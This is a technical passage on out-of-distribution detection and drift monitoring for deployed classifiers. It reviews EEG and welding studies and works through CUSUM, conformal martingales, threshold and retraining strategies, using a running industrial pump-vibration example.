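| Reference to a neighbouring electrode (bipolar) | 75% / 43% | 76% / 45% | 62% / 44% | 72% / 56% | 79% / 86% |
| Only activity above 8 Hz kept | 45% / 52% | 44% / 49% | 68% / 79% | 64% / 72% | 29% / 15% |
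| Only activity below 15 Hz kept | 51% / 56% | 51% / 56% | 54% / 56% | 56% / 56% | 54% / 52% |

With a few exceptions, the four scores that use the classifier's output performed near or below chance. Stronger changes did not reliably make detection easier. For the high-pass filter on TUAB, the AUROC of energy rose from 56% at a cutoff of 2 Hz to 68% at 8 Hz, but it fell from 50% to 45% as the sampling-rate mismatch grew. The bipolar reference made the TUAB classifier less confident and the CAUEEG classifier more confident, so the direction of the error again depended on the network.

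On TUAB, the AUROCs of MSP and ODIN never differ by more than 0.7 percentage points. Bomatter and Gouk assumed no access to OOD data for tuning, so they ran ODIN with the values from the original image experiments, T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. The temperature could not affect the ranking because TUAB has only two classes, and the input perturbation, set by ε, was evidently too small to matter. A larger perturbation might help, but an engineer would have no obvious way to choose its size.

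Energy's results, by contrast, sometimes differed from MSP's by more than 20 points on TUAB. With two classes, this can happen only if the mean logit varies between inputs, so training did not keep it constant in this network.

On TUAB, MSP had an AUROC of 38% for windows with the wrong sampling rate, meaning that the classifier was usually more confident about the distorted windows than about the undistorted ones. This may be because halving every frequency makes a healthy rhythm look like slow activity, which neurologists often read as a sign of abnormality and which the classifier may have recognised with confidence. A similar mistake could happen at the pump if someone changed the accelerometer's sampling rate, because every vibration frequency would shift and a normal rhythm might match that of a known fault.

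#### Scores that did detect the changes

The Mahalanobis distance was better than the output-based scores at detecting shuffled channels and new references, but much worse than chance when the filter removed slow activity. Slow activity usually makes up much of an EEG signal, so removing it may have shrunk the features towards their average. That would make the altered windows look more typical than the originals.

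The best detector overall was SITN, which uses a separate network trained to model the EEG signals without labels. Its AUROC was between 87% and almost 100% for the changes in the table. SITN needs much more training than a post-hoc score. Bomatter and Gouk, who also helped to develop it, trained its network for a million steps, compared with 50,000 for the classifier.

A model of the signals is not enough by itself. Scoring each window by its likelihood under the same network gave an AUROC of 1.6% for the strongest low-pass filter on TUAB. Simpler signals received higher likelihoods, and completely flat ones received the highest. At the pump, such a detector might rate the flat line from a dead accelerometer as the most normal reading.

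More data generally improved detection, and adding windows from new people helped more than adding the same number from people already in the training set. For a pump detector, this suggests recording more pumps before recording each pump for longer.

#### Predicting errors in altered recordings

Using the wrong sampling rate made the diagnosis much less accurate. On TUAB, the classifier was 80.5% accurate on original windows and 67.5% accurate on an equal mix of original windows and copies with the wrong sampling rate. This implies about 54.5% accuracy on the altered copies. Guessing would give roughly 50%, so a detector should have flagged these copies.

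Bomatter and Gouk then let the system abstain from labelling some windows. They set SITN to reject about 1% of original windows, and used MSP to reject windows whose predicted label had less than a 60% estimated chance of being right.

| Rule | Original windows: accepted / accuracy | Original and altered windows: accepted / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 100% / 80.5% | 100% / 67.5% |
| MSP | 88.1% / 83.8% | 89.2% / 69.3% |
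| SITN | 98.5% / 80.8% | 49.5% / 80.7% |
| Both | 86.9% / 84.1% | 43.7% / 84.1% |

MSP made the system more accurate on original windows, which supports using MSP to predict errors. Bomatter and Gouk conclude that MSP measures the model's uncertainty and SITN measures unfamiliarity, and that a safe system needs both.

Since the two groups were equally large, the same figures imply that MSP rejected about 12% of the original windows but only 10% of the altered ones. Accuracy on the altered windows it accepted works out at about 55%, hardly better than without any rejection. At this threshold, MSP predicted errors on the original data but almost none of that ability remained on the altered data.

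Accuracy generally rose with MSP but dropped among the most confident predictions, even for original windows. Treating the highest-scoring predictions as the most reliable would therefore miss these errors.

A high AUROC is not always desirable in this test. SITN detected the strongest low-pass filter on CAUEEG almost perfectly, although Bomatter and Gouk report a smaller effect on accuracy there. It also had an AUROC of 82% when a filter lowered the upper limit of the signal from 50 Hz to 45 Hz, a change that may well be harmless. MSP, ODIN and energy stayed at about 50%. A crew that wanted alerts only for harmful changes might prefer that result, but these scores were no better at detecting the change when the classifier had almost completely failed.

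#### A different person

In a smaller experiment, Bomatter and Gouk trained a classifier of imagined hand movements on one person's data and tested it on that person and eight others. This is similar to training a classifier on one pump and using it on another. Accuracy fell considerably for six of the eight new people.

MSP ranked the two people on whom the classifier did best as the most familiar, but it ranked third a person on whom the classifier did worse than guessing. Energy and most of the other detectors marked this person as highly unfamiliar. Only SITN clearly separated the original person from all the others. The experiment included only nine people, too few to estimate how common such failures are.

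### The welding study

Hahn and colleagues used the data most like a factory's. They used the current and voltage during each welding cycle to predict whether the weld was satisfactory. They trained on 48,758 cycles and validated on 4,676 from overlap joints, where one metal sheet lies on another, and tested on 104,531 cycles from T-joints, where one sheet stands upright.

The two quality labels stayed the same, so this is a sudden covariate shift caused by a different product. The share of satisfactory cycles also rose, from 38% in training to 56% in the test, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in scores to the type of joint.

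Their own detector uses the autoregressive loss of a transformer that predicts each part of the signal from the parts before it. A high loss means the signal was hard to predict. In their summary, the detector beats MSP and ODIN and provides a reliable trigger for retraining. They also write that post-hoc methods, including energy, often struggle with temporal shifts in manufacturing data. But they report no results for energy, and they tested only a single abrupt change of joint, which cannot show how any score behaves as data drift gradually.

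#### What their score measures

The comparison uses a new metric instead of AUROC or FPR95:

score = (β · ID + ID − OOD) / (β · ID + ID)

Here ID and OOD stand for the classifier's performance on the two groups of data, and β is a weight. Performance is measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The idea is that a good system classifies ID data well and does badly on data it calls OOD. With β = 0.5, the value that Hahn and colleagues chose, the formula simplifies to

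score = 1 − (2/3) · (OOD / ID)

The score is 1/3 (0.33) if the classifier does equally well on both groups, higher if it does worse on the OOD group, and lower if it does better. The last column of the table uses this relation to convert each published average into the ratio of the two F1 values. All results are for the same type of transformer model, trained five times with different random seeds.

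| Detector | Published score | Implied F1 on OOD group, divided by F1 on ID group |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive loss | 0.35 ± 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Vacuity (an estimate of missing evidence) | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| MSP | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 1.05 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 1.08 |
| ODIN | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 1.13 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.05 ± 0.14 | 1.43 |

The best detector's score is therefore barely above the value that would mean no difference. With MSP and ODIN, the classifier apparently did slightly better on the group that should have been unreliable.

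The metric's meaning depends heavily on how the two groups were formed, which its description leaves unclear. Most likely, the ID group contains the cycles a detector accepted and the OOD group those it flagged. The description also mentions an OOD test set, which suggests that one group contains overlap joints and the other T-joints. With that split, however, all detectors applied to the same classifier would get the same score, because they don't affect its predictions. The scores differ, so each detector must have influenced the split.

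On that reading, the metric measures whether a detector finds cycles that the classifier gets wrong, rather than whether it can tell a T-joint from an overlap joint. A detector that flagged every T-joint and no overlap joint could still score poorly if the classifier worked well on T-joints.

F1 also depends on the mix of labels. If satisfactory welds are the positive class, a classifier that labels every weld satisfactory has an F1 of 0.67 in a group where 50% of welds are satisfactory and 0.75 in a group where 60% are. The ratio of these values is 1.13, the same as for ODIN. A modest difference in the mix of labels between the accepted and flagged cycles could therefore produce results like those in the table, even if the detector's scores were unrelated to the classifier's errors.

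The differences between detectors are also small compared with how much each detector's results vary between runs. The autoregressive loss beat MSP by 0.05. If the five runs of each are treated as independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.04, so the lead could easily be chance. The lead of 0.10 over ODIN is borderline. Vacuity did about as well as the autoregressive loss and varied less between runs.

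The quality classifier has two classes, so MSP and ODIN without its input perturbation would rank the cycles identically. They should also flag the same cycles, because the threshold was chosen from that ranking. The gap between 0.30 and 0.25 must therefore come from ODIN's input perturbation or from a difference in how the scores were programmed.

The study is therefore weak evidence against MSP and ODIN, and no evidence about the energy score. It is also weak evidence for the autoregressive loss, at least for detecting single OOD cycles.

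#### The retraining simulation

The second experiment is more relevant to a plant that has to decide when to retrain its classifier. Hahn and colleagues simulated a deployment in 53 steps, each with new welding runs that used new combinations of settings from the two types of joint. They compared never updating the classifier, updating it at every step with a mix of old and new data, and updating it only when the autoregressive loss crossed its threshold.

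The classifier that was never updated got steadily worse. The third policy updated selectively, at 17 of the 53 steps, and needed 67.9% fewer labels than constant updating. Labels are expensive here because someone has to cut the weld open to inspect it. The selective policy did worse than constant updating around steps 10 to 15, when new settings first appeared, and roughly caught up after step 20.

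This result is encouraging for selective retraining, but it doesn't show that the detector chose the right steps. The experiment didn't include a policy that updated at every third step, which would also have used 17 updates. If that policy had done equally well, the saving would be due to updating less often rather than to the detector. The simulation also didn't use MSP, ODIN or energy as the trigger.

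The steps in the simulation are a sequence of changed settings rather than a record of months on a production line. The data published with the work, *Metal Arc Welding* (2025), identify the experiment and welding run for each cycle but include no dates. The simulation may be a good model of a factory that often switches products, but it provides no information about how quickly sensors age or how scores change between seasons.

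### The missing test over months

None of these studies followed MSP, ODIN and energy on the same equipment through months of real drift. The brain-computer interface study comes closest in one respect, because it trained on earlier sessions and tested on a later one. But the known and unknown movements in its test both came from the later session, and it did not report how far the scores had shifted since the earlier sessions. If all the scores shifted together, the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold set on the earlier sessions would become useless.

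A suitable test could use the existing 36-month gas-sensor record described in the previous section. A researcher could train a classifier on five of the six gases in the first batch and set a threshold for each score on held-out measurements from that batch. Keeping the classifier and thresholds fixed, the researcher would then measure, for each score in each later batch, the share of known-gas measurements wrongly flagged and the share of sixth-gas measurements detected. False alarms would have to be counted separately for each gas, since the mix of gases changes from batch to batch.

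The pump's owner could do the same by storing a few windows an hour, along with their logits and the dates of repairs and sensor changes. The owner could recalculate MSP and energy from the stored logits, but ODIN's perturbation requires the windows and the original network. After a year, the owner would know how often each score would have raised a false alarm in each month. The detection rate would be harder to measure, because it requires recordings of at least one real fault outside the known classes, preferably from more than one month.

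## Keeping a detector useful on a changing stream

An engineer who stores the pump's scores can also act on them as they arrive. Monitoring the scores as a sequence takes the least work and leaves the classifier and its threshold unchanged. Moving the threshold takes a little more work. Updating the classifier usually requires new labels, and adding a different kind of score may require training a second model.

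### Monitoring the sequence of scores

Suppose again that the negative energy of ID windows has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2, with the threshold at 7.71. If wear lowers the mean to 10, a drop of half a standard deviation, the share of flagged windows rises from 5% to 13%. The shift is detectable sooner in the average score than in the alarm count, because the average also uses the scores of windows above the threshold.

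The average of 64 independent scores has a standard error of 2/√64 = 0.25, so a drop of 1 is four standard errors. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) does the same job without storing old scores:

m_t = λ · s_t + (1 − λ) · m_{t−1}

Here s_t is the newest score, and a small λ gives the average a long memory.

A two-sample test can detect a growing spread, which averages miss. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a reference sample and a recent one. With 1,000 independent scores in each sample, a gap above 0.061 is significant at the 5% level. The drop to 10 produces a gap of about 0.20, and an increase in the standard deviation from 2 to 3, with no change in the mean, produces a gap of about 0.10.

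The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If a crew repeats the test every day and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes more generally that guarantees for a fixed sample size do not extend to continuous monitoring.

#### CUSUM by hand

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, is designed for continuous monitoring. It adds up how far each score falls short of the old mean, measured in standard deviations:

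u_t = (11 − s_t) / 2

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + u_t − k)

The sum starts at zero and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a level h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero while nothing is wrong. Engineers usually set k to half the drop they want to detect, which is 0.25 here.

| Score | Shortfall u | Shortfall minus 0.25 | Sum C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 9.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
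| 12.5 | −0.75 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 9.4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.75 |

All six scores are above 7.71, so the ordinary detector flags none of them, but the sum is already growing. After the drop, each window adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, so the sum takes about 8/0.25 = 32 windows to reach an alarm level of 8.

The average number of windows before an alarm is called the average run length. For independent, normally distributed scores, a standard approximation is

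run length ≈ [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²)

where Δ is the average change in the sum per window, before any reset to zero, and b is h + 1.166. After the drop, Δ is 0.25 and the formula gives 29 windows, slightly fewer than 32 because it allows for the resets. Without a drop, Δ is −0.25 and the formula gives 738 windows. At one window a second, that is a false alarm every 12 minutes.

Raising the alarm level to 24 lengthens the detection time to about 93 windows but reduces false alarms to one every 27 days. This is worthwhile for the pump, since a minute's delay hardly matters for wear. The documentation for SAS, a statistics package, describes designing a chart this way, by choosing k and h to get suitable run lengths with and without a shift.

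These figures don't hold when scores are autocorrelated, because low scores then come in runs and the sum accumulates them. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, as in the earlier AR(1) example, false alarms come minutes apart by a rough calculation, even with an alarm level of 24. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) finds that autocorrelation has a significant effect in a similar model, and *Optimization design of the CUSUM and EWMA charts for autocorrelated processes* describes adjusting the alarm limits as a remedy.

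A simple precaution is to monitor one-minute averages instead of single windows. In the AR(1) example, neighbouring averages have a correlation of only about 0.09, and the drop to 10 equals about one standard deviation of the averages.

The engineer can then set the alarm level from real data. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a block bootstrap, which builds artificial histories from blocks of consecutive observations to preserve most of the correlation. The method adjusts the alarm level until the average number of observations before a false alarm reaches its target. For the pump, the blocks should be much longer than a typical run of low scores and come from periods when the motor was healthy.

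#### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence from the conformal p-values introduced earlier. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each window, bets on whether its p-value will be high or low. With a bet of ε, the window multiplies the wealth by

1 + ε · (p − 0.5)

If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 whatever the bet. The wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

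After the drop from 11 to 10, the pump's p-values average 0.36. A constant bet on low values (ε = −1) then raises the wealth by about 10% per window, so it reaches 20 after about 31 windows. But the same bet loses about 4% per window while the scores are normal. If the drop came after 1,000 normal windows, the gambler would need about 460 windows just to recover the losses.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) remove most of this delay in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers. A new gambler begins betting at every window, so one starts at the time of the shift with its full share. They tested the method on an image classifier, using the entropy of the softmax output as the score, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. After 8,000 clean images, the new method raised an alarm after a median of 51 corrupted images, compared with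 245 for an earlier martingale.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona also prove that some delay is unavoidable. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a small fixed level, the delay has to grow at least logarithmically with the time before the shift. CUSUM avoids this because its guarantee is weaker: it limits only the average rate of false alarms, and one is certain to occur eventually. The new method's memory use grows with the square of the number of observations, so an engineer would have to feed it hourly averages instead of every window.

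The choice of reference data also affects how well a test detects a shift. A standard martingale ranks each score among all the scores so far. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that, after a change, these include post-change scores, which make later data look less unusual.

A fixed reference set prevents this, but its p-values are no longer independent because they all depend on the same reference scores. The paper therefore calculates the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ones. With 999 reference scores, a new score can fall into any of 1,000 gaps. If 3 of the 500 new scores so far have landed in one gap, the next lands there with probability (3 + 1)/(500 + 1,000).

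| Method | Usual assumption about the scores | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average | Independent, with a known mean and spread | Chance of a false alarm at each check |
| Two-sample test | Independent within and between the samples | Chance of a false alarm in each test |
| CUSUM | Independent, with a known mean and spread | Average time between false alarms |
| Conformal martingale | Exchangeable, so that their order carries no information | Chance of ever raising a false alarm |

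Autocorrelation violates the assumption in every row, including the martingale's.

### Moving the threshold

If monitoring shows that the scores have shifted and the motor is healthy, the engineer can move the threshold. A sliding quantile automates this, for example by resetting the threshold every day to the 5th percentile of the last 30 days of scores. This brings false alarms back to about 5% after a sensor ages. But it also keeps the share of flagged windows near 5% when a fault caused the shift, which can hide the fault.

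Suppose a fault lowers the average score by 0.02 a day, from 11 to 7 over 200 days. By the end, the original threshold of 7.71 flags 64% of windows. The sliding threshold is based on scores that are about 15 days old on average, so it lags the falling scores by only 0.3. It never flags more than about 7% of windows, which gives the crew almost no sign of the fault. If the same fault appears suddenly, the sliding threshold flags 64% of windows at first. After 15 days, half of the scores used to set the threshold come from the fault, and it flags only 10% of the windows.

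Leaving flagged windows out of the calculation causes the opposite problem. The 5th percentile of the remaining scores is the 9.75th percentile of all scores, so the threshold rises and flags nearly 10% of healthy windows. The next update takes this to 14%.

With a fixed reference set, data from a fault never becomes part of the reference, but false alarms become more frequent as harmless drift accumulates. Using both a fixed and a sliding threshold is better than relying on either alone. The sliding threshold limits how many alarms the engineer has to check each day, and the gap between the two measures how far the pump has moved from its original state. The engineer can require an inspection whenever the gap exceeds, say, half a standard deviation.

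#### Separate thresholds for operating conditions

Many score changes come from conditions that the plant already records, such as speed, load or season. In the earlier example, where the detector had 1% false alarms for nine months and 17% in winter, separate thresholds for the two periods would bring both rates to 5%. A conformal p-value computed only from calibration windows of the same condition keeps its guarantee within that condition, as long as those windows and the new window are exchangeable.

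Calibrating separately for each operating condition requires more data. Three speeds, three loads and two seasons make 18 combinations, and even with 100 independent windows for each, the true false-alarm rate is uncertain by about 2.2 percentage points. The condition must also be something that a fault cannot change. If the software infers the load from the motor current, a fault that raises the current may move the affected windows into the high-load group, where they look normal.

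When only the proportions of different conditions have changed, an alternative is to reweight the reference windows. If hot days rise from 5% of the data to 60%, each hot window gets a weight of 60/5 = 12 in the p-value and each other window gets 40/95 = 0.42. Prinster and colleagues build a martingale from such weighted p-values so that it adapts to mild shifts and still raises an alarm for harmful ones. They also use a second martingale that monitors only the inputs. An alarm from the weighted martingale but not from the second suggests that the link between inputs and labels has changed. Checking for this requires the correct labels, which a pump's owner rarely gets right away.

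#### Using a few labelled alarms

Inspecting a sample of alarms gives an estimate of how many are false, but not of how many faults the detector misses. The estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. If 15 of 20 inspected alarms are false, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all alarms that are false runs from 51% to 91%.

Adding the 15 false alarms to the calibration set would bias the threshold, because the detector flagged them for their low scores. When an inspection finds a healthy motor, it is better to add a random sample of all windows from that period, including accepted ones.

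If the crew regularly confirms windows as ID, a simple rule can control false alarms even while the data drift. After each confirmed window, the threshold θ changes by

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + γ · (0.05 − f_t)

where f_t is 1 if the detector flagged the window and 0 if not, and γ sets the speed. Adding up these changes over T windows gives

average of f = 0.05 − (θ_{T+1} − θ_1) / (γT)

If the threshold stays within a limited range, the last term shrinks as T grows and the false-alarm rate approaches 5%. For example, if γ = 0.02 and the threshold falls by 2 over 10,000 windows, the false-alarm rate over those windows was 6%. The result does not assume independence, but it applies only to confirmed windows and does not limit the rate of missed faults. If the software treats every unconfirmed window as ID, the rule becomes another sliding quantile and can likewise adjust to a fault and stop flagging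 it.

### Updating the classifier

A new threshold cannot help if the classifier's labels are wrong or if drift has mixed up the ranking of ID and OOD windows. The engineer then has to update the classifier. The safest procedure uses alarms as a reason to collect labels, and not as labels themselves:

1. After a sustained alarm, such as one from CUSUM, the crew inspects the motor and labels some flagged windows and a random sample of accepted ones.
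2. The engineer retrains the classifier on a mixture of old and new windows.
3. The engineer scores held-out windows with the new classifier and sets a new threshold. ODIN's step size needs a new choice too.
4. The new classifier scores stored recordings of faults left out of training. If detection has become worse, the old classifier stays in use.

The welding simulation described earlier suggests that such triggers save labels, although it did not compare them with a fixed schedule.

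The old windows in step 2 prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Gupta and colleagues describe the usual remedy, experience replay, which minimises α times the loss on new data plus (1 − α) times the loss on stored old data. They also warn that updating a network can substantially alter the internal features that OOD detectors depend on.

Adding a class changes the scores. If the loose mounting becomes the pump's fourth class, with a logit of 0 for a normal window, that window's logits go from 4, 1 and 0 to 4, 1, 0 and 0. MSP falls from 0.936 to 0.920 even though the window and its other logits are the same. A threshold from the three-class model therefore no longer means what it did.

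#### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed classifier from unlabelled inputs. One common form recomputes the means and variances that the network uses to normalise its activations. This can correct for a change in sensor gain, but it can shift the activations when one class becomes more common.

Another form of adaptation trains the network to make more confident predictions on recent inputs by lowering the entropy of its softmax outputs. For a window with logits 2, 1 and 0, one gradient step of size 1 on the logits raises MSP from 0.67 to 0.75. The step is the same whether the window shows normal operation or an unknown fault, so adaptation can erase the low confidence that MSP relies on to detect the fault.

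Temp-SCONE, by Naiknaware and colleagues, is designed to keep detection stable while retraining the classifier at every time step. It extends an earlier method, SCONE, which trains the classifier so that images from known classes, including distorted ones, have an energy below a negative margin and images from new classes have an energy above zero. Temp-SCONE adds a penalty when the classifier's confidence changes too much between time steps. Training requires labelled examples of the known classes at every step, as well as a mixture of known, distorted and unknown images.

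The tests of Temp-SCONE used photographs from ten successive periods and a century of American school portraits. On the ten-period photographs, Temp-SCONE made a convolutional network more accurate on noisy images but had mixed effects on OOD detection. With a vision transformer, it improved both accuracy on noisy images and OOD detection, and FPR95 was lowest in the later periods.

It did not help when whole datasets replaced one another. In one test, the convolutional network's FPR95 rose from 4% on CIFAR-10 to 49% on the next dataset, Imagenette, compared with 45% for SCONE. Accuracy fell from 93% to 5%, which is below chance for ten classes, probably because the two datasets have different classes. This was therefore not a temporal shift like one pump changing over time.

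T-QPM, by Naiknaware and Sekeh, leaves most of the model unchanged. It uses CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and text in the same space. It compares each image and its caption with the names and typical appearance of the known classes, which gives four similarity scores. At every time step, it recalculates the typical appearance from labelled images and learns two numbers that weight the scores, but the threshold stays fixed.

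In a test with 100 known classes and everyday photographs from the COCO collection as OOD data, T-QPM's FPR95 rose from 17.4% in an early period to 20.5% in a late one. Between the same periods, the FPR95 of MCM, which is essentially MSP computed from CLIP's similarities, rose from 31.1% to 39.3%.

This comparison deserves little weight. MCM's published FPR95 rises by exactly 8.2 points for all five OOD collections in that test, and changing the network adds exactly 2.0 points in every case. Real measurements are unlikely to be this regular. Elsewhere, the paper also gives a different figure for T-QPM's early result, 10.3%, apparently for the same setting.

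Both methods were tested only on images, and vibration windows have no captions. For the pump, the more useful idea is to update the description of each known class with fresh labelled data while keeping a fixed threshold for comparison.

#### Learning from inputs that should be rejected

A classifier that adapts to unlabelled data can come to accept a new fault as a known class. Suppose it tracks the average features of the windows it labels "imbalance", and the features of windows from a loose mounting lie four units from that average. If 30% of the windows it labels "imbalance" come from the loose mounting, the average moves 1.2 units towards the new fault. More loose-mounting windows then look normal for the "imbalance" class, and including them moves the average further.

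One safeguard is to learn only from clear cases. In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) update the known classes with images that score above a high threshold and a set of unknown classes with images that score below a low one, and they make no update for images in between. This removes ambiguous inputs but not confident errors, such as a loose mounting classified as "imbalance" with a probability near one.

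Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TINS* that a detector that keeps collecting OOD examples can include unusual images of known classes, and so learn to treat a known class as unknown. Their method keeps the learned examples away from the centres of the known classes. Together with other changes, this reduced the average FPR95 on ImageNet to 6.7%, from 14.0% for a similar earlier method.

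For the pump, the simplest protection is to adapt the classifier only to data from periods when an inspection found the motor healthy. A frozen copy of the original classifier should run alongside the adapted one so that operators can see if the two increasingly disagree.

### Adding a different score

Some faults never change the logits, so neither a new threshold nor better monitoring will help detect them. The alternatives below use information that is lost in the logits. They need thresholds and monitoring too, because their scores also drift.

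#### Distances between features

For a window with features h and classes centred at μ_c, the Mahalanobis distance is

D(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary and correlate within classes. In the earlier example, a loose mounting makes one of 64 features ten times as large without affecting any logit. If that feature normally has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and varies independently of the others, the change adds (9/0.2)² = 2,025 to the distance, which is about 64 for a normal window.

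The score adds little computation because it reuses the classifier's features. Fitting it requires training data because Σ has 2,080 separate entries to estimate for 64 features. *OOD-RL-Bench* lists the score's main weaknesses as its sensitivity to errors in Σ and its assumption that the data form roughly elliptical clouds. The benchmark adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ when the estimate is unstable.

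Feature distances can also react strongly to harmless drift. If the 64 features are independent and each shifts by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to nearly 40%, because the distance adds up the small shifts. An engineer who chooses this score to detect hidden faults should therefore expect to recalibrate it more often.

#### Likelihoods and prediction errors

A generative model learns which readings are probable without using class labels, so it can respond to a strange signal that the classifier ignores. An autoregressive model does this one reading at a time. Its loss for a window is

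−log p(x) = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with constant variance, the loss equals the sum of squared errors, up to a scale factor and an added constant. The loss rises when familiar readings appear in an unfamiliar order.

The main weakness is simple signals, which are so easy to predict that their loss can be low even when they are OOD, as in the earlier EEG test. An engineer should therefore flag unusually low losses as well as high ones. An autoencoder, which compresses a window and reconstructs it, has a related problem. *OOD-RL-Bench* notes that autoencoders can reconstruct some OOD inputs too well.

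These models need separate training and add computation for every window. A small autoregressive model may run easily on the pump's controller, but a large transformer may not.

#### CODiT

CODiT trains a second network to recognise how someone has altered a window in time, for example by reversing it, shuffling parts of it or changing its speed. The network learns from ID windows and should make more errors on signals with an unfamiliar time structure. CODiT converts each error into a conformal p-value by comparing it with errors on calibration windows. It repeats this for several random alterations and combines the p-values with Fisher's method:

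F = −2 · [log p_1 + … + log p_m]

Three p-values of 0.1 combine to about 0.03. The formula treats them as independent, but they all come from the same window, so the engineer should check the false-alarm rate on held-out data.

Each alteration needs a separate pass through the network, which multiplies the computation required. The method also needs signals whose direction and pace are recognisable. A steady hum sounds almost the same in reverse, so the network would make many errors on normal windows and do little to reveal a fault.

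#### Seasonal ratio scoring

Seasonal ratio scoring separates a signal into a pattern typical of its class and a remainder. "Seasonal" refers to a repeating pattern within the signal, such as one pump revolution, and not to the time of year. Generative models then estimate the likelihood of the whole signal and of the remainder, given the class. The score is

SR(x) = p(x | class) / p(remainder | class)

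Dividing by the likelihood of the remainder can cancel properties that make a signal simple or complex regardless of its class, which addresses the weakness of ordinary likelihoods on simple signals. The detector accepts ratios within an interval found on in-distribution (ID) data and flags any outside it.

The method requires generative models for both parts, and the signals must line up with the class pattern. It works well for a pump running at constant speed. If the speed varies, the software must first align the windows with the shaft's rotation, or ordinary changes in speed will look like faults.

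### From symptom to response

The alarm record narrows down the cause, but an inspection or a sample of labels usually has to confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms rise slowly over weeks | Sensor ageing, mechanical wear, a growing fault, or a known class becoming more common | Compare scores with the fixed reference for each predicted class, and test the sensor with a known vibration | Repair the cause if possible, and move the threshold only after an inspection finds a healthy motor |
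| Alarms jump on one day and stay high | A new sensor, a changed sampling rate or a sudden fault | Read the maintenance log and compare the raw signal before and after the jump | Correct the settings, or calibrate again for the new sensor; inspect the motor if the log shows no change |
| Alarms come in bursts | Autocorrelation, outside disturbances, a rare operating condition or an intermittent fault | Match the bursts with speed, load and nearby activity | Use a threshold for that condition and set the alarm rule with a block bootstrap; inspect unexplained bursts |
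| Alarms return every winter | Too few winter windows in training or calibration | Compare false-alarm rates by month over a full year | Add winter data or use a winter threshold |
| Alarms fall well below the expected rate | Higher sensor gain, a dead sensor or other drift that raises the scores | Look for flat signals and unusually high scores | Repair the sensor, add an upper limit to the score and calibrate again |
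| Few alarms while accuracy falls | A new labelling standard, a fault that resembles a known class, or a sliding threshold that has absorbed a change | Label a random sample of accepted windows, apply the original threshold and compute feature distances | Retrain if the labels have changed, add a feature-based score for hidden faults, or restore the fixed threshold |
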